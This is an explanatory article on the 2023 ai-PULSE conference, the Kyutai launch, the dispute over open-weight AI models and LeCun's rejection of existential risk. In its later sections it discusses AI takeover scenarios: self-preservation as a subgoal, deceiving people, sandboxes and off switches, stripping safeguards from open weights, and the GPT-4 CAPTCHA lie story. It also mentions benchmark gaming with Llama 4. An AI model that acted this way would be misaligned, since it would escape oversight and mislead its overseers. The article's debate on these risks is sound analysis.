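# Yann LeCun, Xavier Niel and the ai-PULSE conference in Paris, November 2023

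## The November 2023 conference and what is on record of LeCun and Niel

ai-PULSE is an annual conference on artificial intelligence in Paris. Scaleway, a French cloud-computing company, runs it at Station F, a large startup campus. Scaleway belongs to the iliad Group, the telecoms business of the billionaire Xavier Niel, who also built Station F. The first edition took place on 17 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, and Niel used it to launch a non-profit AI laboratory called Kyutai. One of the laboratory's three scientific advisers was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

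Niel is a self-taught entrepreneur who, according to ai-PULSE's speaker biography *Xavier Niel* (2025), co-founded France's first internet service provider in 1993 and created the provider Free in 1999. In 2013 he founded 42, a free coding school where students learn from one another. LeCun is a French computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Fortune (2025), LeCun convinced Meta to open a Paris branch of FAIR, its research laboratory, in 2015. By autumn 2023 he was publicly arguing that AI models should be open and that fears of existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, had no basis.

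A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. A foundation model is any large general model that people use to build many different applications. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. In 2023 most people, including the speakers at ai-PULSE, loosely called such models "open source". Strictly, open source AI also requires the code and information needed to rebuild the model. Open science means publishing methods, code and results along with the model, which Kyutai promised to do.

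### 17 November 2023 at Station F

The advance notice, Maddyness' *Brainstorm by Scaleway* (2023), gave the event a different name and advertised 1,000 attendees, 50 speakers and three stages. The conference had keynotes in the morning and technical sessions in the afternoon. For the afternoon, ai-PULSE's *2023 Agenda* (2023) lists talks on building datasets, hardware and navigating regulation, as well as closed workshops by the chipmakers NVIDIA and Ampere.

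Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, appeared by video from Silicon Valley, in conversation with Aude Durand, iliad's deputy chief executive. He told an audience in the room that NVIDIA put at more than 1,000 that a "second wave" of AI had begun, because industries outside technology were adopting it and countries were recognising that they needed "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a country or region controls itself. NVIDIA stood to gain from this advice, since countries that followed it would need more of its chips. Scaleway's new supercomputer, Nabuchodonosor or "Nabu", ran on 1,016 NVIDIA H100s. When Durand asked about open source, Huang called himself a "huge fan" and credited it with much of the previous decade's progress.

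President Emmanuel Macron sent a video address congratulating Kyutai's backers and asking private investors to invest alongside the state. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, attended in person. He told the audience that France might have lost some battles in the digital war, but not this one. He supported open models because, he said, they stimulate innovation. Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* (2023) is the source for both men's remarks and for most of the surviving written record of the afternoon.

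Arthur Mensch, the head of the young Paris company Mistral, gave a more technical talk about memory. A standard LLM keeps every earlier token (a word or part of one) in memory while it generates the next. With Mistral's "sliding window attention", the model draws directly on only a fixed number of recent tokens. Mensch said this cut the number of tokens held in memory by a factor of four, which lowers the cost of running the model. Mistral 7B, the company's first model, could run on a recent smartphone.

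Meta's speaker on the programme was Thomas Scialom, a research scientist who presented Llama 2, the company's open-weight LLM. He expected LLMs to start making their own tools. A model would write a small program, run it, compare the output with what it had expected, and learn from the difference. Scialom left open whether such models understand anything or merely produce plausible text, but predicted that more computing power would yield "better models with the same recipe in five years' time". LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, was noticeably less hopeful about LLMs. In a post from about the same date, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, he wrote that scaling LLMs was giving diminishing returns and that the next leap would need a new architecture. Both could be right, since a better LLM need not be a step towards human-level intelligence.

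### The launch of Kyutai

Niel announced the new laboratory with two other founders: Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping group CMA CGM, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Berthelot and Patel (2023) reported in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* that iliad and CMA CGM were each contributing €100 million and that Schmidt's contribution was undisclosed. Kyutai (2023) gave the total as nearly €300 million in its press release. These figures are not enough to calculate Schmidt's share, because Niel also mentioned "many private partners" in the release and The Decoder reported contributions beyond those of the three founders.

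French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* joked that, given the price of computing power, €300 million should keep the lights on for a few months. At his midday press conference, Niel said ChatGPT's initial budget was €100 million a year. At that rate, Kyutai's money would last three years. He added that Kyutai could also build on other people's open source work. Kyutai would also use Scaleway's supercomputer, and according to The Decoder, Scaleway would supply the chips at cost. Some of the laboratory's money would therefore go back to Niel, who owned Scaleway.

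Niel said Kyutai had "no business objective or roadmap" and that anyone could use its models, "even AWS", Amazon's cloud arm and a far larger rival of Scaleway. His reasons were partly about Europe's independence. He did not want French children to grow up using only things made elsewhere, and he told the press conference that he would like to talk about "French AI imperialism". According to Scaleway, he also explained "open science" as making the models' source code public. The researchers went further in Kyutai's launch post, promising to share models, code and technical details for each project.

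The six founding researchers were Patrick Pérez, who became chief executive, Alexandre Défossez, Edouard Grave, Hervé Jégou, Laurent Mazaré and Neil Zeghidour. Pérez had been scientific director at the car-parts maker Valeo. Zeghidour had led a team on generative audio at Google DeepMind, and Mazaré had worked at DeepMind and the trading firm Jane Street. Grave had co-led the development of Meta's original LLaMA model. Jégou had joined FAIR's Paris laboratory when it opened in 2015 and later directed it. Four of the six (Défossez, Grave, Jégou and Zeghidour) had worked at FAIR, which LeCun founded.

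The list ended with a scientific committee of three. Yejin Choi, a professor at the University of Washington, studies language and how human intelligence differs from that of large models. Bernhard Schölkopf is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. LeCun, the third member, kept his job at Meta.

LeCun welcomed the laboratory in a post, calling it "a new non-profit AI research lab based in Paris dedicated to open science" and adding, "The founding members are top notch." The copy on Hugging Face is undated, but it appears next to his post on the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, which was news that same day, 17 November. He did not mention the conference or his own seat on the committee. A little earlier, he had also welcomed an accelerator for AI startups that Meta, Scaleway and Hugging Face were setting up at Station F, so Meta and Niel's companies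 were already working together.

### Whether LeCun and Niel spoke on stage

No recording, transcript or report of a conversation between LeCun and Niel at the 2023 conference is known. The ai-PULSE agenda listed Huang, Niel and Schmidt for the opening session. LeCun appears in neither of Scaleway's two recaps, the collection of quotes and *3 AI predictions for 2024, from ai-PULSE*. Kyutai's press release includes his biography but places only the scientific team and the three founders at the launch. In their coverage of the announcement, Berthelot and Patel for Bloomberg and French Tech Journal put Niel on stage with Saadé and Schmidt. *Feedback on Europe's first AI conference*, by Golem.ai, a company that took part, names the same three keynote speakers as the agenda. LeCun advertised the event beforehand and listed Schmidt, Huang and Niel as the keynote speakers.

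*AI New Horizons 2023* (2023), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), announced LeCun as a speaker at a symposium in Hong Kong on Saturday 18 November, the day after ai-PULSE, and a group photograph from the university shows that he was there in person. Hong Kong is seven hours ahead of Paris in November and the flight takes at least twelve, so he could just about have appeared at Station F in the morning, but would have missed much of the Saturday if he had appeared in the afternoon. The fireside chat on record for that weekend took place in Hong Kong, where LeCun discussed open source AI with Harry Shum and Pascale Fung, two of the symposium's organisers, according to AAP's *Top AI experts share insights at HKUST-Greater Bay Area Association of Academicians*.

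LeCun's absence from the written accounts makes a conversation with Niel at the conference unlikely, but does not rule it out. Scaleway included a junior colleague of LeCun's from Meta when promoting the conference, and a conversation between the host and a Turing Award winner would have been one of the best things it had to advertise. But the written accounts are selective. The agenda's opening session does not list Saadé, Barrot or Macron, who all took part in some form, and the recaps quote only a fraction of some 50 speakers. LeCun could have sent a video message, as Macron did, or spoken to Niel in a side session that nobody wrote up. Scaleway pointed readers to YouTube for all of the day's sessions, and Kyutai posted a video of its launch. Those recordings could settle the question.

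The home page for the next edition, ai-PULSE's *Europe's Premier AI Conference* (2024), lists Niel among the speakers but not LeCun.

### LeCun at ai-PULSE in December 2025

LeCun's documented appearance at ai-PULSE was at the third edition, on 4 December 2025. Anyone who remembers seeing both men at the conference may well be remembering that morning, because ai-PULSE's *Replay 2025* (2025) lists them both under "Opening Keynote". However, that heading covers eight people and several separate talks. *ai-PULSE 2025* (2025), by the organiser, Scaleway, says that LeCun shared the stage with Pim de Witte, head of the startup General Intuition, and that Aude Durand moderated. *A Day at ai-PULSE 2025*, by an attendee, nirs123 (2025), also describes a session with LeCun and de Witte, without Niel.

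By then LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company around what he called advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. His main argument was that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence by growing larger, because most of what people know is not in text. He said the best systems could pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads, yet no robot could do what a five-year-old can. Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) quotes him on the claim that scaling up current technology leads to general intelligence: "I think that's bullshit, if you'll pardon my French." The robot example shows a gap, but it does not show that further progress with current methods cannot close it. For that, LeCun relied on his argument about what text leaves out.

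His alternative was the world model, a system that learns to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions, and can therefore plan. He thinks generating video frame by frame is a poor way to build one, because the physical world is much harder to predict than language. He favours a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next rather than every pixel. De Witte compared an LLM to a snowball rolling downhill with no idea that it is about to hit something. According to nirs123, LeCun said that images and video are harder to collect than text but hold far more information, and the session touched on simulation, video games and smart glasses as sources of training data. LeCun also said that training a world model takes a few thousand GPUs, the chips used for AI, far fewer than a leading LLM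 needs. If that is right, Europe's shortage of giant computing clusters matters less for this kind of work. Scaleway's 2023 machine already had about a thousand GPUs.

LeCun argued that open research makes for the fastest progress and attracts the best scientists, who will not join a laboratory that forbids them to talk about their work. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Bets on Paris, Not Palo Alto, for AI's Next Revolution* adds a political argument. American companies were becoming less open, with even Meta "rethinking its strategy", while the best freely available LLMs came from China. LeCun wanted models that people could easily modify and that were not already aligned with the Chinese government's political views.

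LeCun said Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized by generative models", so this kind of work had to happen elsewhere, in Paris for instance. His company would be global, with research groups particularly in Europe, where he thought a good deal of talent was going to waste. De Witte agreed, saying that when hiring in the United States he kept meeting people who were "very LLM-pilled". Both men were recruiting for European laboratories at the time, so praising the local talent also helped them recruit. De Witte then announced a scientific partnership between General Intuition and Kyutai, the laboratory that Niel had launched at the same conference two years earlier with LeCun as an adviser.

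## The case for open models and the objections to it

LeCun set out his case for open models in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023, two months before the first ai-PULSE. He made the more combative half of it in an interview and a series of posts that October. He argued that open research speeds up progress and that AI systems are safer when outsiders can inspect them. He expected people to get most of their information through AI soon, so he considered control by a few companies a greater danger than misuse. He therefore wanted governments to regulate AI products and leave open research alone.

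### The argument in autumn 2023

In his written *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun compared AI to ordinary software. Academics and corporate laboratories shared code from the 1950s onwards, and the internet still runs on open source programs such as Linux. He thought AI companies would do better to build on a common model than to train dozens of separate ones, because each company's improvements could then help the others.

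LeCun argued that openness makes models safer because researchers with access to a model can look for vulnerabilities and fix them in public. But he told the senators that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency and on standards for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

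He also told them that openness would keep America ahead. If the United States shared its current tools, it would improve its foundation models faster than adversaries could build on them, and those models would "represent and share our values". This is in tension with what he wrote a month later, when he worried about the whole world depending on a few American and Chinese companies. His answer is that anyone can retrain an open American model to suit another language or culture.

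In October LeCun questioned his opponents' motives. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* summarises an interview in which he called it "incredibly arrogant" of leading companies to think that only they could develop AI safely. On 29 October, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He said they were attempting regulatory capture by seeking rules that would keep competitors out, and that the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners, were "giving ammunition" to this campaign. He argued that if regulation killed open source AI, a handful of companies would "control people's entire digital diet". According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he imagined AI platforms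 to which the public would contribute, as it does to Wikipedia.

The practical conclusion was to regulate products, not research and development. In the collection of his posts on Hugging Face, LeCun recommends an essay by Julian Togelius, a New York University colleague, who argued that controlling research would take "unacceptable levels of policing". The distinction between research and products is clear enough for a company selling a medical chatbot, but much less clear for released weights, which are a research result that anyone can quickly turn into a product.

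### Niel's European version

Niel began his argument at ai-PULSE with researchers. "We know that scientists need to publish," he said, according to Scaleway, and he complained that GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) tolerated this less and less. LeCun could agree with this, even though his employer, Meta (formerly Facebook), was one of the companies Niel was criticizing.

LeCun and Niel differed over how much a model's origin matters. LeCun wanted a global commons, in which origin matters little as long as people can adapt the model. The Decoder reports that in a later documentary he described the AI race as one between open research and the proprietary world, not between regions. Niel wanted Europe to be able to make its own models. Llama 2 largely met LeCun's concern but did not address Niel's, because it was American.

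Niel also had Scaleway's customers to consider. Damien Lucas, the company's chief executive, told the same press conference that clients complained of having only American products to choose from. But AWS could also profit from Kyutai's free models. Europe would keep for itself the researchers who knew how to build the next model. Keeping them is a good reason to fund a laboratory, but a weaker reason to expect that the laboratory will make Europe independent.

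### Meta opens, closes and partly reopens

Llama 2 was the best example in support of open models in 2023. When Meta released it that July, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports LeCun's account of the decision, which he gave at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in June 2026. He said that Meta's leaders debated the release every week, and that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued hard for it. Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." This is one participant's memory, and it puts him on the winning side, but it suggests that the decision could have gone the other way.

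Openness also served Meta's business interests. The journalist Billy Perrigo credited it with winning over developers, attracting talent and putting pressure on rivals. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted Llama to become an operating system for AI, like Android for phones, and to earn money from services around it. LeCun's charge that his opponents' principles suited their employers therefore applied to him as well. The Decoder countered that a scientist of his standing could choose his employer. He has since left Meta and still makes the same argument, which is better evidence that his position did not depend on his job there.

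A company that opens its models for profit can close them again when openness stops being profitable. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, and LeCun later admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve its scores. Zuckerberg lost confidence in those involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group, The Decoder reported. Meta abandoned its open approach late that year, according to La Télé's *IA : Zuckerberg défend les modèles ouverts face à la Chine* (2026). LeCun left partly because of talk of restricting what FAIR could publish.

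Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with a small release and an essay in which Zuckerberg called keeping the most powerful systems locked away the most dangerous scenario. It announced Muse Spark Open on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kitson (2026) noted in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Lambert (2026) points out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that any company earning more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence to build Muse Spark Open into a product, and that the restrictions extend to the model's outputs.

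All this makes LeCun's case less convincing as a plan for supplying the world with open models, because for years that plan depended largely on one company's strategy. It does less to weaken his claim that openness speeds up research, since Llama 2 set off a wave of startups and closed laboratories also build on published methods. Still, the most capable models of 2026 are closed, and openness has so far done more to spread capabilities than to advance them.

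### Inspection, safeguards and misuse

Amodei had put the main safety objection to another Senate committee on 25 July 2023, a date given by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, cut off a user or change the model's behaviour. After an uncontrolled release, Amodei said, "It's entirely out of your hands." The 77 organisations that signed an open letter defending open weights in July 2026 conceded this point, according to PPC Land.

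Safeguards have a similar weakness. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can reverse those adjustments. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of this at a few thousand dollars of computing. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training against misuse and advised users to add their own guardrails, but an attacker will not add them.

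LeCun answered these objections at the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026, where he gave a keynote and then took questions from Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Richardson describes the event in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. LeCun said that closed models are not secure either, because users can always find a prompt that gets round the safeguards. That is true, but the company running a closed model can block the prompt and ban the user.

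His main reply was that the dangers are "very, very widely overstated", according to the United Nations transcript. He argued that LLMs almost never provide information that is not already in a library, and that having a recipe for a biological weapon is far from having the weapon. If a model can find security holes, he said, defenders can use it to close them, and defenders are "certainly" faster and more numerous than attackers. He compared restricting access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism".

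The case of GPT-2 partly supports him. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, withheld the full version of the model because it considered it too dangerous. Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size, 观察者网 reports. This suggests that producing the convincing fakes people feared did not require the full version.

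The library argument fails for cyberattacks, though, because LeCun himself named coding and mathematics in the same speech as the two areas where LLMs can invent new things, and a program that breaks into a computer is code. His remaining argument concerns the race between attackers and defenders. The House committee wrote that in September 2026 an American developer had found a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu able to build complete attacks by itself. It was about as good at this as an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Within weeks, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. One set of break-ins does not prove that attackers are winning, and a closed model might have served as well, but the break-ins are hard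 to reconcile with "certainly".

Biology is a harder case for the defence. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other protections take years even when all goes well. LeCun's point about laboratory work is the right reply for now, but it weakens as models get better at guiding people through that work.

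Published weights let outsiders inspect only part of an AI system. Sergio Gago, chief technology officer of the data company Cloudera, spoke after LeCun at the UN. He supported open source but said it could not simply mean publishing weights, because AI begins with data and infrastructure. He described an open model that runs on proprietary formats and cloud interfaces as a locked system with "an open door painted into it". The House committee worried that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, even though anyone can download and test them. Weights let researchers run as many tests as they like on a copy that will not change, but researchers often need the data and training code as well to find out why a model behaves as it does. Kyutai's promise of open science went some way towards meeting this need, and further than most releases that are called open source.

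### Who controls an open model

The events of 2026 have given the most support to LeCun's fear of concentrated control. In June, Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Ars Technica reported in *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Gago told the UN audience that customers who thought they had bought a capability had discovered that they "only rented permission to use it". Days after the ban, LeCun said at VivaTech that governments were right to want sovereignty in AI, Maddyness reported. That brought him much closer to Niel's 2023 position.

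The ban also affects the objection that released weights cannot be recalled. Because nobody can withdraw them, a French hospital can keep using a model, but so can a criminal. Anyone who wants the hospital to keep its access has to accept that the criminal will too, so the argument depends on how dangerous a particular model is.

Owning a current model does not guarantee access to future ones, because training a leading LLM costs so much that few can do it. Gill said that America had 75% of the world's training compute and that five billion people had only 5%. LeCun accepts that most countries cannot build a good LLM alone. His solution is Project Tapestry, run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that he advises. Each participant trains a shared model on its own data and computers, then exchanges only the updated parameters with the others, so it never has to hand over its data. LeCun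 thinks the result could surpass the proprietary systems. The AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* reports a first trial across four sites, including partners in India and Australia, and describes it as "a first result, not a finished answer". The trial shows that the method can run across continents, but not whether it can compete with companies like Meta, which planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

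For now, the top open models that people use are mostly Chinese. Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Lambert estimated that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He ranked Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese models but thought the gap had roughly halved.

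On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, called US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings of their inquiry, begun in April, into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The models were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairmen compared them to Huawei's network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove, and said a model is harder to trace because developers can adapt and rename it. They also warned that Chinese companies were starting to tighten their licences, and that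 Beijing had reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models from foreigners.

LeCun predicted to the Senate that openness would keep America's foundation models ahead of its adversaries'. This has not held for open models, though he can fairly reply that American companies stopped doing what he recommended. Keeping their models closed did not protect those companies either. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and a developer can do that to a closed model without access to its weights.

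The chairmen's proposals include an American open-weight programme as well as a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote such open-weight models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The chairmen object more to the supplier than to openness, and in this they sound more like Niel than LeCun.

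### The charge of regulatory capture

Google and OpenAI, two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun accused in 2023, signed the July 2026 letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The third, Anthropic, did not. Three days later Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

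LeCun was not persuaded by this. Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that on 22 November he replied to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony, claiming that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2. There is some evidence of such lobbying. PPC Land cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open source models. But the source did not name the laboratories, and Amodei's published position is against a ban.

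Mandatory testing could still stop some open releases. Since users can strip out an open model's safeguards, a serious test would have to examine the model without them, and it might fail where a closed model with the same abilities passed. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, so testing would not affect most open research. LeCun told the Senate that not every model should be open. They disagree about whether anyone but the developer should be able to stop the release of the few most powerful models.

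## LeCun's rejection of existential risk and the replies

LeCun was willing to see powerful models released partly because he did not expect AI to escape human control. On 13 June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and trusted experts to keep the machines safe. He disagreed with Hinton and Bengio more about whether people could control AI than about how capable it would become.

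LeCun's case combines several independent claims. He argued that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He expected developers to test new systems in isolation before giving them any power, and he thought future systems could pursue objectives that people set, within guardrails the systems cannot break.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun defended this position in a debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead that spring's call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. LeCun's partner was Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

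LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, set out the four positions and admitted that he favoured the motion. Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future. LeCun did, but he thought people would keep it under control, and he compared the risk of extinction to that from an asteroid. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the AI risk above 10%. Von Wendt also credited Bengio with an estimate of 10% to 50%, but Bengio replied in the comments that this was the chance of superhuman AI, not of extinction, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop.

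Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI posed an existential threat, and afterwards 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won because they had gained votes. But the voting system broke down on the night and people voted later by email, so the change may not reflect a real shift in opinion.

### Whether LLMs lead to human-level intelligence

LeCun had made his case against LLMs that spring in a conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, who also opposed the pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that people mistake fluency for intelligence. He said a leading LLM had trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read. He added that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet there were no fully self-driving cars, and no robot could clear a dinner table.

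These examples show that people learn from much less data, but a machine may still reach the same ability with much more. For example, in a post that autumn, preserved on Hugging Face, LeCun himself welcomed figures suggesting that Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer accidents than human drivers. He added that the cars had needed detailed maps, many kinds of sensors and a decade of data collection.

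Bengio agreed that LLMs lacked "System 2" thinking, the slow deliberation a person does before acting. But he told the debate's moderator in an interview (Griffiths, 2023) that the advances that had changed his mind came only from more computing power and data, and that many researchers were now looking for the missing ingredients. He said finding them might take a few years or decades. He would worry even if it took 20 years, because societies are slow to act, as they have been on climate change.

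LeCun answered that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. That is a reason to put off the detailed engineering, but a less convincing one for dismissing the danger, particularly since he and Bengio had similar timelines.

LeCun also told Griffiths that LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe". He said that if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He bet that LLMs would disappear within five years, by June 2028, and that more controllable systems would replace them. His confidence about safety therefore depends on his being right about the limits of LLMs.

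LeCun gave a more technical account of those limits in a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question, while people think longer about hard questions and do so by imagining scenarios. He allowed that mathematics, and perhaps coding, was a special case because people work those problems out on paper.

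Later evidence fits that exception well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI published it that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun had described LLMs as a means of spreading knowledge rather than generating it, according to French Tech Journal. The proof refutes that as a general statement, though he had also told the United Nations in June that LLMs could invent new things in mathematics and coding.

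AI agents' success at ordinary paid work is harder for him to explain. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The agent still fell short on most projects, but one would not expect a rise this large in 13 months from a method that had stopped improving.

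LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, though not on physical tasks such as clearing a table. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. But the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and small variations.

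Whether today's agents are still LLMs in LeCun's sense depends partly on definition. In 2023 he meant systems that learn mainly from text and produce one token after another. Most agents are still built around such a model, but developers now also train it by rewarding successful solutions, connect it to tools and let it write out many intermediate steps before it answers. Each token still takes the same computation, but a hard problem gets more tokens, which meets part of his objection. LeCun had expected changes of this sort, writing in November 2023 that nearly every top laboratory was trying to replace token prediction with planning.

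LeCun told Thompson that some system would reach human level, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". That wording means no achievement could prove him wrong. A system's design matters more for safety than its name, and today's agents are much closer to the systems he called intrinsically unsafe than to the replacements he wanted.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

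LeCun's best-known argument against an AI takeover comes from biology. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made it four years earlier in the *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator". LeCun argues that humans want to dominate one another because they are a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, have no such desire. Evolution gave humans this drive, and engineers have no reason to give it to machines. He added that even among humans, the smartest are not generally the ones who want to lead.

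Bengio replied that an AI could seek control without a drive to dominate. He told Griffiths that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, since an agent has to survive until it has finished. To survive, it may need to control its surroundings, which could mean pleasing people or fooling them. Tegmark compared this to how humans have wiped out other species, mostly as a by-product of wanting something else, such as the money from cutting down a rainforest. LeCun's own example of orangutans counts against him here, because they are endangered largely by people who clear their forests with no wish to dominate the animals.

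LeCun called this idea preposterous as well. In posts from spring 2023, which readers quote in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023), he wrote that AI systems would take over or destroy humanity through negligence only if someone specifically designed them to. He added, "Whereas we will obviously design them to not do so." This assumes that a system will have only the aims its designers intended, which Bengio doubted.

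There was little evidence either way in 2023. News reports had claimed that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had been prompting the model throughout and had suggested using a hired worker. The model could not access the web. Bengio did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

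Tegmark thought people paid too little attention to a slower danger, in which nobody loses control of any particular machine. Companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that did not, until people were neither in charge nor economically useful. Obedient AI would not help, because the pressure comes from competition with other people. LeCun expected that everyone would be like a boss with a team of very intelligent assistants. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become capable enough to replace people in every part of life.

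### Sandboxes and the off switch

LeCun did not think superintelligence would arrive overnight. According to DailyAI, he wrote in April 2023 that people were "hyperventilating about AI risk" only because of the "hard take-off" scenario, in which humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system. He expected developers to start with something about as clever as a rat or a cat, run it in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) in a data centre with an off switch, and improve it step by step. He also expected that they would not build a system they could not make safe.

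LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen with AI was that nobody would find a way to make such systems safe, in which case nobody would release them. He cited two precedents. In the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the US government funded Project Orion, a nuclear-powered rocket. Both were abandoned because of the danger.

Tegmark replied that companies had already ignored the obvious precautions. For years, he said, researchers had advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to code or manipulate people, and companies had since done all three. Drug companies had also promised to regulate themselves, until scandals led governments to make them prove their products safe before selling them. One reader of the *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people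 would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. Unlike a nuclear car, which looks dangerous from the start, an AI model may be useful and profitable for years before anyone can show that it is dangerous.

Thompson pressed LeCun on his favourite comparison, the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable after decades of work. Thompson said that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI had almost no regulation. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also has to pass careful tests and get official approval, but that chatbots did not need this because the risk of major harm was small. He said people had been using them for over two years and "the world has not ended".

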